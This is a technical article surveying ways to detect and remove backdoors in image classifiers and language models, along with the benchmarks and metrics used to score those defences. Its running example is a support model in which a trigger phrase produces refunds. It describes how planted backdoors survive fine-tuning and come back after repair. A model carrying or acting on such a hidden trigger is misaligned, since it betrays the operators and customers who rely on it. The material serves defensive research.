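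Clean examples provide little training signal against a backdoor, however. A model that already sorts tickets well makes few errors on them, and none of the tickets contains "lavender invoice", so training never penalises the refund. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three unusual words. The control, further training on ordinary web text, did not lower the attack success rates. *The Trigger in the Haystack* cites a 2024 experiment in which the backdoors of "sleeper agent" models also resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

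Fine-tuning through an adapter such as LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning but can be even weaker at removing backdoors. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) attributes this to weight changes whose singular values are too small to overcome what the model has already learned, and which align poorly with the parts of the weights that respond to the trigger. In moderate-sized models, a modified form of LoRA with larger, better-directed changes reduced attack success more than standard LoRA did.

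### Fine-Pruning

Fine-Pruning assumes that an image classifier stores its backdoor in neurons that respond only to the trigger, so these neurons should be inactive on clean images. The defender runs a small set of clean images through the model and records the average activation of each neuron in a late layer. The defender then sets neurons to zero one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on other clean images begins to drop. If four neurons average 2.1, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.02, the defender removes the one averaging 0.02 first. Finally, the defender fine-tunes the remaining network on labelled clean images.

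Pruning and fine-tuning make up for each other's weaknesses. Pruning removes idle neurons, which fine-tuning hardly affects because a neuron with no output contributes nothing to the error. Pruning misses a backdoor that shares its neurons with the intended task, but those neurons are active on clean images, so fine-tuning can at least change them.

### Distillation from a fine-tuned copy

Neural attention distillation, or NAD, uses two copies of the suspect classifier. The defender fine-tunes one copy on clean images and calls it the teacher. The other copy, the student, then learns to give the right labels and also to resemble the teacher in its middle layers. "Attention" here has nothing to do with attention in language models. It means a map of where in the picture a layer is most active, which the program computes by squaring the activations at each position and adding them up. The student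 minimises

classification error + β · (distance between the student's and teacher's maps)

where β sets how much the resemblance counts. A label supplies one fact about a picture, while the maps supply a number for every position in several layers. Matching them therefore puts pressure on parts of the network that a correct label would leave alone. Reese and colleagues report that NAD can neutralise backdoors with clean data amounting to 5% of the training set.

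If fine-tuning has not weakened the teacher's backdoor at all, the student has nothing better to imitate. The control runs of Bouger and colleagues therefore suggest that this method may work poorly on language models.

### Unlearning a trigger

A company that knows the trigger can teach the model to ignore it. It adds "lavender invoice" to a few hundred old tickets, pairs each with the correct answer, and includes them in the fine-tuning data, so that training treats any undeserved refund as an error. In experiments by Bouger and colleagues, 20 training steps suppressed the backdoor when 1% of the training texts contained the trigger followed by a normal continuation. Each step covered about 4 million tokens, so the training was short compared with pretraining but not trivial.

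Trigger inversion can supply an approximate trigger when the real one is unknown. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which deals with images, chooses a treatment based on the mask that inversion recovers. If the mask is compact, which suggests a genuine patch, the method trains an adapter to give patched images their correct labels. If the mask is large and diffuse, which suggests a trigger spread over the whole image, the method falls back on fine-tuning with clean data, because such a trigger overlaps heavily with features of clean images.

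I-BAU combines the search and the repair in one calculation. It needs a small set of labelled clean inputs, and solves

minimise over θ [ maximise over δ: (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) ]

with a limit on the size of δ. The inner problem looks for one change δ that, added to every picture xᵢ, does the most to push the classifier f away from the right labels yᵢ. The outer problem adjusts the weights θ so that the classifier gets the labels right in spite of it. The I stands for "implicit": when the program updates the weights, it takes into account that the worst δ will shift in response. A planted trigger is by design a single change that works on almost any picture, so it should be among the first things the search finds, or at least close to them. The limit on δ is a weak point, since a trigger that changes the picture more than the limit allows is outside the search. With text, I-BAU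 runs into the same gaps between words that make trigger inversion difficult.

### Selective amnesia

SEAM, from a TrojAI team at Peraton and Indiana University, uses catastrophic forgetting to remove backdoors. The defender first trains the suspect model on clean inputs with random labels, so that it loses both its proper task and the backdoor. The defender then retrains it on a small set with correct labels. This restores the proper task but not the backdoor, because the set contains no examples of the backdoor behaviour. SEAM needs neither the trigger nor a reference model.

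Its developers found that it outperformed other removal methods on images and text. It probably suits classifiers best. A small dataset can restore a road-sign classifier's one narrow task, but a model that answers customers draws on most of what it learned in pretraining, which a few thousand support tickets would not restore.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 removal methods in 122,236 experiments and found that most newer methods were not substantially better than two early ones.

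### Repairs for language models

Several methods from 2026 remove a backdoor from an adapter by arithmetic alone. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes one that finds the directions along which a backdoor acts and removes them from the adapter's weights. The method cut attack success from nearly 100% to below 10% without retraining and kept most of what the adapter had learned.

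The calculation is a projection. Suppose u is a list of numbers of length 1 that represents the backdoor's direction in a layer's output. If the adapter adds an output h, the repaired adapter adds

h′ = h − (u · h) u

which is h without its component along u. The hard part is finding u. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, compare a layer's activations on 12 ordinary instructions with and without an added phrase, and take the direction in which the adapter's output changes most. This reduced attack success from 60.4% to zero in under five seconds.

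Harmless endings such as "thank you" led to almost the same direction as the trigger. An adapter of the size Fu and Gao used can change a layer's output in only eight independent directions, and one of these tends to be much stronger than the others. Almost any added phrase therefore has its largest effect along that direction, which the backdoor also relies on. Removing one direction should not be enough if an adapter spreads the backdoor evenly over all of them, and Fu and Gao met this limit with Spark-X2.6, a 4-billion-parameter model. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also repairs adapters, by realigning their directions layer by layer. The repair takes less than 20 seconds to construct, and it beat earlier defences in tests with five attacks on three models.

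If the company's uploader trained all the weights instead of an adapter, a result from Bouger and colleagues may help. They found that unlearning one backdoor could weaken others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, teaching the model to ignore a trigger for German also suppressed a trigger for French, as did unlearning triggers that changed capitalisation. The effect on a second backdoor was strongest where unlearning each one changed similar parts of the network. A defender could therefore plant a few backdoors, remove them, and hope that this also removes an unknown one. A similar method in Antipov's report plants different backdoors in copies of the suspect model, looks for components that they all affect, suppresses those, and then briefly fine-tunes the model to restore its quality.

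The exceptions in the Llama experiment were two of the eight backdoors, which made the model write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Unlearning the other kinds left both almost fully effective. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner work best on fixed responses, so a recipient could use a detector for those and hope that unlearning transfers to the rest. The same researchers planted nearly all the backdoors in these tests, in much the same way, so a stranger's backdoor may overlap less with the defender's own.

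### Activation steering

Steering changes the model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights as they are. The software takes a direction d, such as a linear probe's, and adds a multiple of it to the activations h, or subtracts it:

h′ = h − α · d

A larger α shifts the activations further. If d is the difference between the activations when the model is about to misbehave and when it is behaving normally, shifting them back along d might disable the backdoor.

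*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried this steering on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters, building d from the six generic questions that Anthropic had used for its probes of sleeper agents. Steering along d worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could instead train the model to unlearn it.

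Probes built from generic questions had detected imminent misbehaviour almost perfectly, but, as with Inria's autoencoder features, this did not provide a way to stop it. Other directions may work better. In *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026) derive directions from pairs of prompts that carry the same harmless meaning in different proportions, and report effective defence against several attacks. For now, a recipient who doesn't know the trigger has little reason to rely on steering.

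### The Fidelity score

A repair that wipes every weight removes every backdoor, so a fair score has to consider what the repair destroys. TrojAI used one called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

The score is the proportional fall in attack success multiplied by the proportion of accuracy kept. A perfect repair scores 1, and a repair that leaves a backdoored model unchanged scores 0.

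Multiplying the two factors hides which one was low. Suppose the company's model sorts 94% of ordinary tickets correctly and has a backdoor that works every time. One repair cuts the ASR to 20% without affecting accuracy, so it scores 0.80 × 1 = 0.80. Another eliminates the backdoor but reduces accuracy by a fifth, to about 75%, so it scores 1 × 0.80 = 0.80. After the first repair, someone who tries the phrase on ten tickets has an 89% chance of getting at least one refund. After the second, the phrase no longer produces refunds, but the model missorts about 250 of every 1,000 ordinary tickets instead of 60. The company would have good reason to reject either repair, but the problems are different, so it needs to see the two factors separately.

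For language models, TrojAI replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. These are some of the results on its mitigation leaderboard from late 2024, with attack success averaged after repair:

| Entry | Attack success after repair | MMLU after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 66.3% | 57.8% | 0.52 |
| SRI | 58.6% | 52.3% | 0.51 |
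| TrojAI's example code | 76.1% | 59.1% | 0.45 |
| Peraton and Indiana University | 75.5% | 55.4% | 0.42 |
| SRI and Stony Brook University | 40.5% | 25.1% | 0.30 |

The last entry reduced attack success the most, but its repaired models were apparently answering MMLU questions at random. Each question has four options, so random answers score about 25%.

Even the best score, 0.52, is less impressive than it appears, because TrojAI's test set also contained clean models, for which Reese and colleagues set the attack factor to 1. A repair that leaves a clean model unchanged therefore scores 1 on it. The leaderboard gives SRI's average MMLU score as 53.4% for backdoored models, 51.0% for clean ones and 52.3% for all of them, which implies that about 57% of the models had backdoors. If Fidelity is an average over the same models, a program that returned every model unchanged would score 0 on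 that 57% and 1 on the other 43%, or 0.43 overall. The best entry beat this by 0.09 and the example code beat it by less than 0.03, while the entry from Peraton and Indiana University scored slightly below it. The same arithmetic suggests that the average attack success before repair was around 80%, so the best entry reduced it by roughly 14 percentage points.

Multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU can also miss harm to a model's written answers, as Harabor and colleagues found in the steering experiments. Choosing an option takes only one token, while a reply to a customer takes perhaps a hundred and has many more chances to go wrong.

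Reese and colleagues conclude from the programme that removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem, and warn that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

### What a low attack success rate leaves open

The ASR after a repair depends on what the tester counts as a successful attack. For the fixed-sentence backdoors, Bouger and colleagues searched the first 25 tokens of the output for the exact string "MY NAME IS BOB". That is reasonable for comparing repairs, but it would miss the backdoor in a model that wrote "My name is Bob". Similarly, the company might find that "lavender invoice" no longer produces refunds, and not notice that the model now closes those tickets without an answer.

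Counting correct answers avoids this mistake. Suppose the repaired model gets 94% of a set of tickets right, but only 30% when the trigger phrase is added. Its ASR for refunds may be zero, yet the trigger still makes the model get about two thirds of the tickets wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

Even if a small test of 200 triggered tickets produces no refunds, the true refund rate could be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level, and an attacker can submit more than 200 tickets. The test also covers only the trigger the company knows about. A repair aimed at "lavender invoice" may leave a variant of the phrase working, or a second backdoor that uses a different trigger.

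A backdoor can also stop working and still leave traces in the weights. Fu and Gao repaired adapters until the ASR was zero, then measured how easily the old behaviour returned. After one brief round of retraining, the backdoor worked again on 91.7% to 100% of triggered prompts for most of the repair methods they tested, including Fine-Pruning and LoRA-Patch. It also returned after repair with the method that had the below-10% result in Antipov's report. A clean model given the same retraining stayed at 0%. The repaired adapters began retraining with an error of 0.40, compared with 2.27 for a new adapter, as one would expect if much of the backdoor was still there.

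Some of these percentages come from only 12 prompts (91.7% is 11 out of 12), but the gap between 11 and none is far too large to be luck. The comparison has to stop after the first round because the clean model had also learned the backdoor by the second, so the backdoor's return at that point would not be evidence about the repair. Fu and Gao designed a repair that removes more directions from both halves of the adapter, and it held attack success at or near zero through the first round. Since they developed this repair alongside the test, it needs independent testing.

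Such traces may not affect a company that never trains the model again, but a company that fine-tunes it every month on new tickets should be more cautious, particularly if outsiders can influence the training data.

Research on removing knowledge from language models suggests the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Removing knowledge and removing a backdoor are different problems, but the usual test for each measures only whether the model still produces a certain output.

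### Run-time filtering with STRIP

A filter can be useful when repairing the model is too risky or the result too uncertain. STRIP, the classic example, relies on the trigger overriding almost everything else in the picture, which is also what makes a backdoor dangerous.

When an image arrives, the program blends it with, say, 100 clean images, one at a time, and runs the classifier on every blend. A picture of a stop sign mixed with pictures of other signs produces a muddle, and the classifier's answers vary and are mostly unsure. If the stop sign has the attacker's sticker on it and the sticker remains visible in the blends, the classifier confidently gives the attacker's label nearly every time. STRIP measures this by the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, averaged over the blends:

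entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. With ten classes, a classifier that has no idea gives each a probability of 0.1, and the entropy is 3.3 bits. If it gives one class 99% and divides the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.1 bits. STRIP flags the image if the average is below a threshold.

The defender sets the threshold using only clean images. For example, if 1% of them have an average prediction entropy below 0.4 bits, a threshold of 0.4 will wrongly flag about 1% of normal traffic. STRIP needs no triggered examples or access to the weights, so it also works on a rented model that returns probabilities. However, it requires 100 extra model runs per input.

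The method depends on a trigger that survives blending and works on almost any picture. Dunnett and colleagues describe attacks that generate a different trigger for each image, so one image's trigger does not work on another. A trigger that acts only on certain classes may also lose its effect in many of the blends.

Text needs a different kind of mixing, because averaging two sentences produces nothing readable. The company could instead replace parts of an incoming ticket with passages from old ones, and check whether the model proposes the same action every time. If a complaint about a broken kettle leads to a refund, and still does after most of its sentences are replaced with questions about opening hours, the remaining words are worth checking for a trigger. The cause may simply be "please refund me", just as "magnificent" can be mistaken for a trigger in reviews. The company would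 have to set its threshold using genuine refund requests as well as other tickets, and might send flagged tickets to an employee instead of rejecting them.

Other filters disturb the model or clean the input. One switches off random neurons over several runs and compares the model's confidence with and without them, assuming that confidence changes less on triggered inputs. Input purification alters every input rather than trying to identify suspicious ones. A TrojAI team at Boston University blurred images to smooth away sharp trigger patterns. For text, a program can paraphrase the user's message, which would probably remove an exact trigger phrase such as "lavender invoice" but not a trigger that consists of a topic.

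The most successful filter in TrojAI's image tests was PSMA, a network that SRI trained on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. It compares the activations for a new picture with those for up to 300 clean reference pictures. One version rejects suspicious inputs and scored a Fidelity of 0.79, compared with 0.52 for simple pruning of the weights. The other version corrects the activations so that the classifier can still give the right answer. It reduced attack success to 7% and kept accuracy on clean pictures at 96% or higher, for a Fidelity of 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues give both figures). But PSMA was trained on 144 backdoored classifiers, with up to 20 triggered pictures for each, whereas the company has only one model and, if the scanner was right, one trigger phrase.

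## What do benchmarks measure?

Researchers can't score a detector on models from a public hub because they don't know which of them, if any, have backdoors. They instead train their own models, some on clean data and others, in the same way, on data that includes a trigger. They check that the backdoors work and that all the models perform well on their intended task. Then they run the defence without revealing which models have backdoors. To score a detector, they count how many backdoored and how many clean models it flags. To score a repair or a run-time filter, they need test inputs with and without the trigger.

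A benchmark's clean and backdoored models should differ only in the backdoor. If the backdoored ones were also less accurate, a detector could score well by spotting poor models. Reese and colleagues describe a related problem in TrojAI, where a badly trained network that kept confusing two classes looked much like a backdoored one. Such errors caused false alarms throughout the programme. The evaluators responded by requiring high accuracy. They also made the models as resistant as they reasonably could to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained model. They left out 28,235 models that missed the accuracy standard or were surplus, more than the 19,264 in the benchmark.

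This selection made the tests fairer, but nobody applies it to the models on a hub. A mediocre clean model from a hub may well set off more false alarms than the clean models in TrojAI did.

### BackdoorBench

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks, datasets and rival defences for their own tests, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) puts 8 attacks and 9 defences into one codebase, with common procedures for preparing data, training and scoring. It tests every attack against each defence and against no defence, using four image datasets, five network designs and five poisoning ratios (the share of the training data that the attacker alters) between 0.1% and 10%, for a total of 8,000 results.

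In a longer *BackdoorBench* paper, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) expanded the codebase to 16 attacks and 27 defences and reported 11,492 results. A public website has the leaderboard, the poisoned data and the trained models, so anyone can rerun a result or try a new defence on the same models.

A grid of this size makes a benchmark's conclusions less dependent on a lucky choice of settings. In an extreme example, ABL, a defence that tries to isolate poisoned pictures early in training, set aside 500 suspicious pictures against one attack. None of them was poisoned at a poisoning ratio of 5%, but all of them were at 10%. Testing only one of these ratios would have made ABL look like either a complete failure or a complete success.

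A recipient can ignore the results for ABL because it requires control of training. Methods for finished models, such as Fine-Pruning and NAD, are more relevant, but BackdoorBench gives them clean data equal to 5% of the training set. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, that is 2,500 images of the same kind the model was trained on.

BackdoorBench reports ASR, clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies correctly, so the company could use it to check whether "lavender invoice" still disrupts its ticket sorting. ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, and any shortfall is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives neither the attacker's answer nor the right one. The sum was usually close to 100% on CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, but mostly was not on datasets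 with 100 or 200 classes, so a defence could stop the attacker's answer without restoring the right one.

The 2024 paper also uses a combined score, the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

A defence that changes nothing gets a DER of 0.5. Of the two imaginary repairs with a Fidelity of 0.80, the one that left an ASR of 20% gets a DER of 0.90, and the one that cut accuracy from 94% to 75% gets 0.91. DER therefore distinguishes between them only slightly better than Fidelity does.

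DER can also rate a useless model above the original backdoored one. Suppose a ten-class model has a clean accuracy of 94% and an ASR of 100%, and someone replaces it with a program that labels every input "cat". If "cat" is not the attacker's class, ASR falls to zero and accuracy to 10%, so DER is (1 − 0.84 + 1) / 2 = 0.58, compared with 0.5 for leaving the model unchanged. A companion score, the robust improvement rate, replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy and gives the same program less than 0.15.

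### What the clean-accuracy column includes

The drop in clean accuracy after a repair depends on how well the model was originally trained, as well as on how much the repair damages it. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) investigated a strange pattern in BackdoorBench, where fine-tuning a backdoored model seemed to improve its clean accuracy for three of the 16 attacks.

The cause was a setting in the training program. Training usually ends with smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights, which make the model more accurate. For these three attacks, the program was set to start reducing the adjustments after 100 passes through the data, but it stopped training at 100. The models were left unfinished, and the defender's fine-tuning completed their training. The pattern does not show up in DER, which counts any gain in accuracy as zero. Of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read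 in full, two used these results to claim that repair does not reduce accuracy.

Xu and colleagues propose also running each defence on a "twin", a model trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned pictures and no working backdoor. In BackdoorBench's tests with a simple patch trigger, fine-tuning lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. I-BAU lowered it by 5.70 points, compared with 3.85 for the backdoored model. A company that used I-BAU as a precaution on a clean model could therefore lose more accuracy than the leaderboard suggests. The loss also depends on how much clean data the defender has. In another experiment, Fine-Pruning lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

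The twin does not change how defences rank against a given attack, because they all start from the same backdoored model. BackdoorBench is still useful for choosing between two repairs, but less so for predicting how much accuracy a recipient will lose with either.

### TrojAI's hidden models

BackdoorBench is open, so developers can tune a defence to its attacks. TrojAI's evaluators tried to prevent this by keeping the test models secret, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests on its own machines.

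In a typical round, teams received a set of labelled training models, developed a detector and sent it to NIST as a container, a single file that includes a program and the software it needs. NIST ran the detector on hidden test models in a virtual machine with no network connection, so teams could not examine those models by hand or have their program send out information about them. NIST then posted the score on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues explain that the aim was to develop automated tools, and a take-home test would have let people solve the cases themselves.

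Scores can still reveal information about a hidden test. A team that submits a new version every 12 hours and keeps whatever raises its score will gradually fit its detector to the test models. NIST kept a third set, the holdout models, to check for this. The table adds up the models from all rounds.

| Type of model | Training | Test | Holdout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 4,694 | 1,060 | 1,036 | 6,790 |
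| Object detection | 265 | 329 | 324 | 918 |
| Text tasks, such as judging reviews | 2,346 | 2,388 | 2,148 | 6,882 |
| Large language models | 25 | 169 | 0 | 194 |
| Cybersecurity, mostly malware detection | 852 | 858 | 858 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning (agents that learn by trial and error) | 588 | 662 | 662 | 1,912 |
| All | 8,770 | 5,466 | 5,028 | 19,264 |

About half the models had backdoors, probably a far higher share than any recipient will encounter. Other parts of the design became more realistic over time. In later rounds, NIST released fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored example, to see whether teams could adapt a general method to an unfamiliar kind of model. The company is in a similar position but has no backdoored example.

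To evaluate repairs, NIST gave each team's program a set of models, sometimes with a little data, and tested the models the program returned on clean and triggered inputs.

The secrecy makes a TrojAI score harder to inflate than a score from an open benchmark, but it also makes failures harder to investigate because a team can't inspect the models its detector misclassified. A recipient would ideally have results from both kinds of benchmark for the same defence.

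### Benchmarks for language models

Large language models are the company's main concern, but they make up only 1% of TrojAI's models. They are expensive to make, and the 194 in TrojAI take up a quarter of the benchmark's 3,259 gigabytes. The first language-model round, in April 2024, had 12 test models and no holdout set. If six of the 12 were clean, one false alarm would have meant a false positive rate of 17%.

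Other benchmarks go beyond images. BackdoorMBTI applies BackdoorBench's approach to text and audio. BackdoorLLM covers language models that generate text, and includes backdoors that attackers plant by poisoning data, editing weights or manipulating activations.

### What each detection metric answers

Suppose a test contains 100 backdoored and 100 clean models, and a detector flags 80 of the backdoored ones and 5 of the clean ones. Researchers can summarise this result in several ways.

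| Metric | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, or recall | 80 / 100 | 80% | What share of backdoored models does the detector flag? |
| False positive rate | 5 / 100 | 5% | What share of clean models does it flag? |
| Accuracy | (80 + 95) / 200 | 87.5% | How often is it right about the models in this test? |
| Precision | 80 / 85 | 94% | What share of its alarms in this test are correct? |
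| F1 | 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 5 + 20) | 0.86 | How well does it combine precision with recall? |

Only the true and false positive rates show how the detector performs on backdoored and clean models separately. The other three metrics also depend on how many models of each kind the researchers put in the test.

All five figures require a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Evaluators can compare detectors before choosing a threshold by using cross-entropy or ROC-AUC, which don't require one.

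Cross-entropy tests stated probabilities. For each model, the penalty is

−ln(probability the detector gave to the truth)

and the final score is the average penalty. If a detector says that a clean model has a 50% chance of having a backdoor, the penalty is 0.69. At 90% it is 2.30, at 99% it is 4.61, and at 100% it is infinite.

TrojAI at first used cross-entropy as its main metric. The early detectors were often right when a probability of 50% or more counted as an alarm, but their probabilities were poor. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting these probabilities and found that they could avoid the worst penalties by never giving an extreme one.

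Suppose a detector classifies 99 of 100 models correctly with 99% confidence, but gives the last model, which has a backdoor, a one-in-a-million chance of having one. Its cross-entropy is about 0.148. If the team raises every probability below 1% to 1%, the cross-entropy drops to 0.056, although the detector has not caught any more backdoors.

The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main metric because it measures how well a detector separates backdoored from clean models and does not depend on the exact probabilities. That was a sensible way to compare research teams, but the exact probability matters to a recipient checking a single model, because it may be the detector's only output.

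ROC-AUC uses only the order of the scores. If a detector gave every backdoored model a 2% probability of having a backdoor and every clean model 1%, its ROC-AUC would be a perfect 1.0, but a company that saw "2%" for its own model would reasonably conclude it had nothing to worry about. ROC-AUC does not test whether the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the models given a probability of 90% have backdoors.

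This difference shows up in TrojAI's results. The pipeline based on weight statistics had a ROC-AUC of 0.95 on both the question-answering models and the second set of game-playing agents. Its cross-entropy was 0.09 on the question-answering models but 0.23 on the agents, so its probabilities were much less dependable for the agents. The leaderboard also computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth. The largest possible penalty for any one answer is 1, so a single very bad answer can't dominate the average.

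### Two detectors with the same ROC-AUC

ROC-AUC does not show where to set the detection threshold. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, but a recipient will use only one of those thresholds. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoored models but also flags more clean ones.

Two detectors can make different errors and still have the same ROC-AUC. For example, detector A might score 80% of backdoored models above every clean model, but be unable to distinguish the other 20% from clean ones. Detector B might score 80% of clean models below every backdoored model, but be unable to distinguish the other 20% from backdoored ones. In 80% of random pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, either detector ranks the two correctly. In the other 20%, it has an even chance of doing so. Both detectors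 therefore have a ROC-AUC of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

| False positive rate | Backdoored models that A catches | Backdoored models that B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 25% |
| 10% | 82% | 50% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, B can flag only a twentieth of the clean models that it confuses with backdoored ones, so it catches only a twentieth of the backdoored models. A hub that scans every upload would want A, because even a small false positive rate would produce thousands of false alarms. A bank installing one model in a payment system might prefer B, if it is able to investigate every alarm and must not miss a backdoor. Neither could choose between A and B from the single figure of 0.90.

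Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean models without a single false alarm. TrojAI's largest test set, with 504 models, had only about 250 clean ones. Two of its other test sets had 144 models each, about 72 of them clean. One false alarm among 72 clean models is a rate of 1.4%, and even with none, the true rate could be as high as 4% at the same confidence level. A vendor that advertises a 1% false positive rate should be able to say how many clean models it tested.

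### What defence papers report

Most defence papers use less demanding tests than TrojAI's. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers, nearly all published at leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, and recorded how each defence was tested.

The figure people are most likely to repeat from the survey is 73%, but its introduction and conclusion word it differently. The introduction says that over 73% of defences "are evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10", while the conclusion says that 73% "evaluate only on" them. (MNIST consists of small grey pictures of handwritten digits.) A paper that used CIFAR-10 and a harder dataset would count towards the first figure but not the second. The survey also found that most defences were tested on three datasets, which is hard to square with the conclusion's wording. It is safer to read the figure as meaning that nearly three quarters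 of the papers used at least one of these two easy datasets.

Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes. Text has received more attention since 2022, but images still dominate. The five attacks that researchers used most often all date from 2021 or earlier.

About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows which defence the recipient will use and plans for it. The share was about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. These figures don't measure how hard researchers tried to defeat their own defences. A weak adaptive test may be worse than none if it convinces readers that a defence withstands such attackers.

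The papers also often omit running time and clean accuracy. Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. About 65% of papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported ASR, but only about 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. Some of these omissions are harmless, since a detector that doesn't modify the model can't change its accuracy. But for defences that repair the model, a low ASR means little without clean accuracy, as the cat program shows.

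Most of the papers also did not discuss how the defence affects a clean model, although the share that did has grown. This is probably the most serious omission for recipients, if most of the models they download are clean. The company would have to measure the effect itself by running the defence on the original 8-billion-parameter model or another version it trusts.

The survey covers nine conferences and no journals, so it leaves out much work, including everything from 2026. But it describes the evidence behind most of the established methods. The table below lists what a recipient might want to know about a defence and which metric, if any, measures it.

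| Recipient's question | Metric that answers it | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Does the detector tend to score backdoored models above clean ones? | ROC-AUC | TrojAI's main detection metric |
| How many backdoored models will it catch if it may flag only 1% of clean ones? | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | Needs several hundred clean test models |
| Can the recipient trust a stated probability of 90%? | Calibration; cross-entropy and the Brier score test it in part | Applies only to a similar mix of models |
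| What score should count as an alarm for this particular model? | | |
| Does the repair stop the known trigger? | ASR | Common |
| Does the model now give the right answer when the trigger is present? | Robust accuracy | Reported by BackdoorBench |
| What will the repair do to a model that was clean all along? | Fall in accuracy on a clean twin | Missing from most papers |
| How long will the defence take? | Run time on stated hardware | About 5% of papers |
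| Will it work against an attacker who expects it? | Detection rate or ASR under an adaptive attack | About 58% of papers consider such an attacker |
| Does the model have a second backdoor that nobody has looked for? | | |
| Is the model the recipient downloaded free of backdoors? | | |

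## Do benchmark results carry over to other models and data?

A published score describes how a defence did on the models its testers chose, and it may not hold for the company's model. Several groups have taken defences with good published results and run them on other datasets, network designs or types of model. Most of the defences did much worse, and some badly damaged the models they were supposed to repair.

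### One set of defences on three datasets

After surveying papers on backdoor defences, Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences with public code on image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes and falls between the other two datasets in difficulty. They used four network designs for each dataset. ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks, the older kind of image model, which builds up its answer from small local patterns. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, based on the same attention mechanism as language models.

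The researchers planted backdoors with five attacks. BadNets pastes a fixed patch onto a picture, Blended lays a faint second image over the picture, WaNet warps it slightly, and AdvDoor adds a faint pattern calculated to mislead networks. Narcissus alters pictures but keeps their correct labels, so checking the labels would reveal nothing wrong. For most attacks, the researchers poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data, and some runs had no attack. They ran every defence with the default settings in its official code. Excluding two detectors, which they counted separately, 2,798 runs finished, while others crashed or ran out of time.

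The better defences did very well on MNIST. PDB, which plants a protective backdoor during training to counteract the attacker's, kept accuracy at about 99% and the ASR below 10%. NAD, which distils a repaired model from a fine-tuned copy, did nearly as well. The table shows results on the harder datasets when the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training data. Without an attack or a defence, the four designs averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

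| Defence | What it works on | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ASR | ImageNet-1K accuracy | ImageNet-1K ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | Finished model | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | Finished model | 40.2% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| BadExpert (a run-time filter) | Finished model | 82.1% | 73.9% | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| Scale-Up (a run-time filter) | Finished model | 63.2% | 62.4% | 19.6% | 84.7% |
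| Trap and Replace | Training process | 55.2% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| PDB | Training process | 64.8% | 36.7% | No result | No result |
| Metasift | Training data | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |

These averages cover only the runs that succeeded, which may be why BadExpert's accuracy is higher than that of the undefended models.

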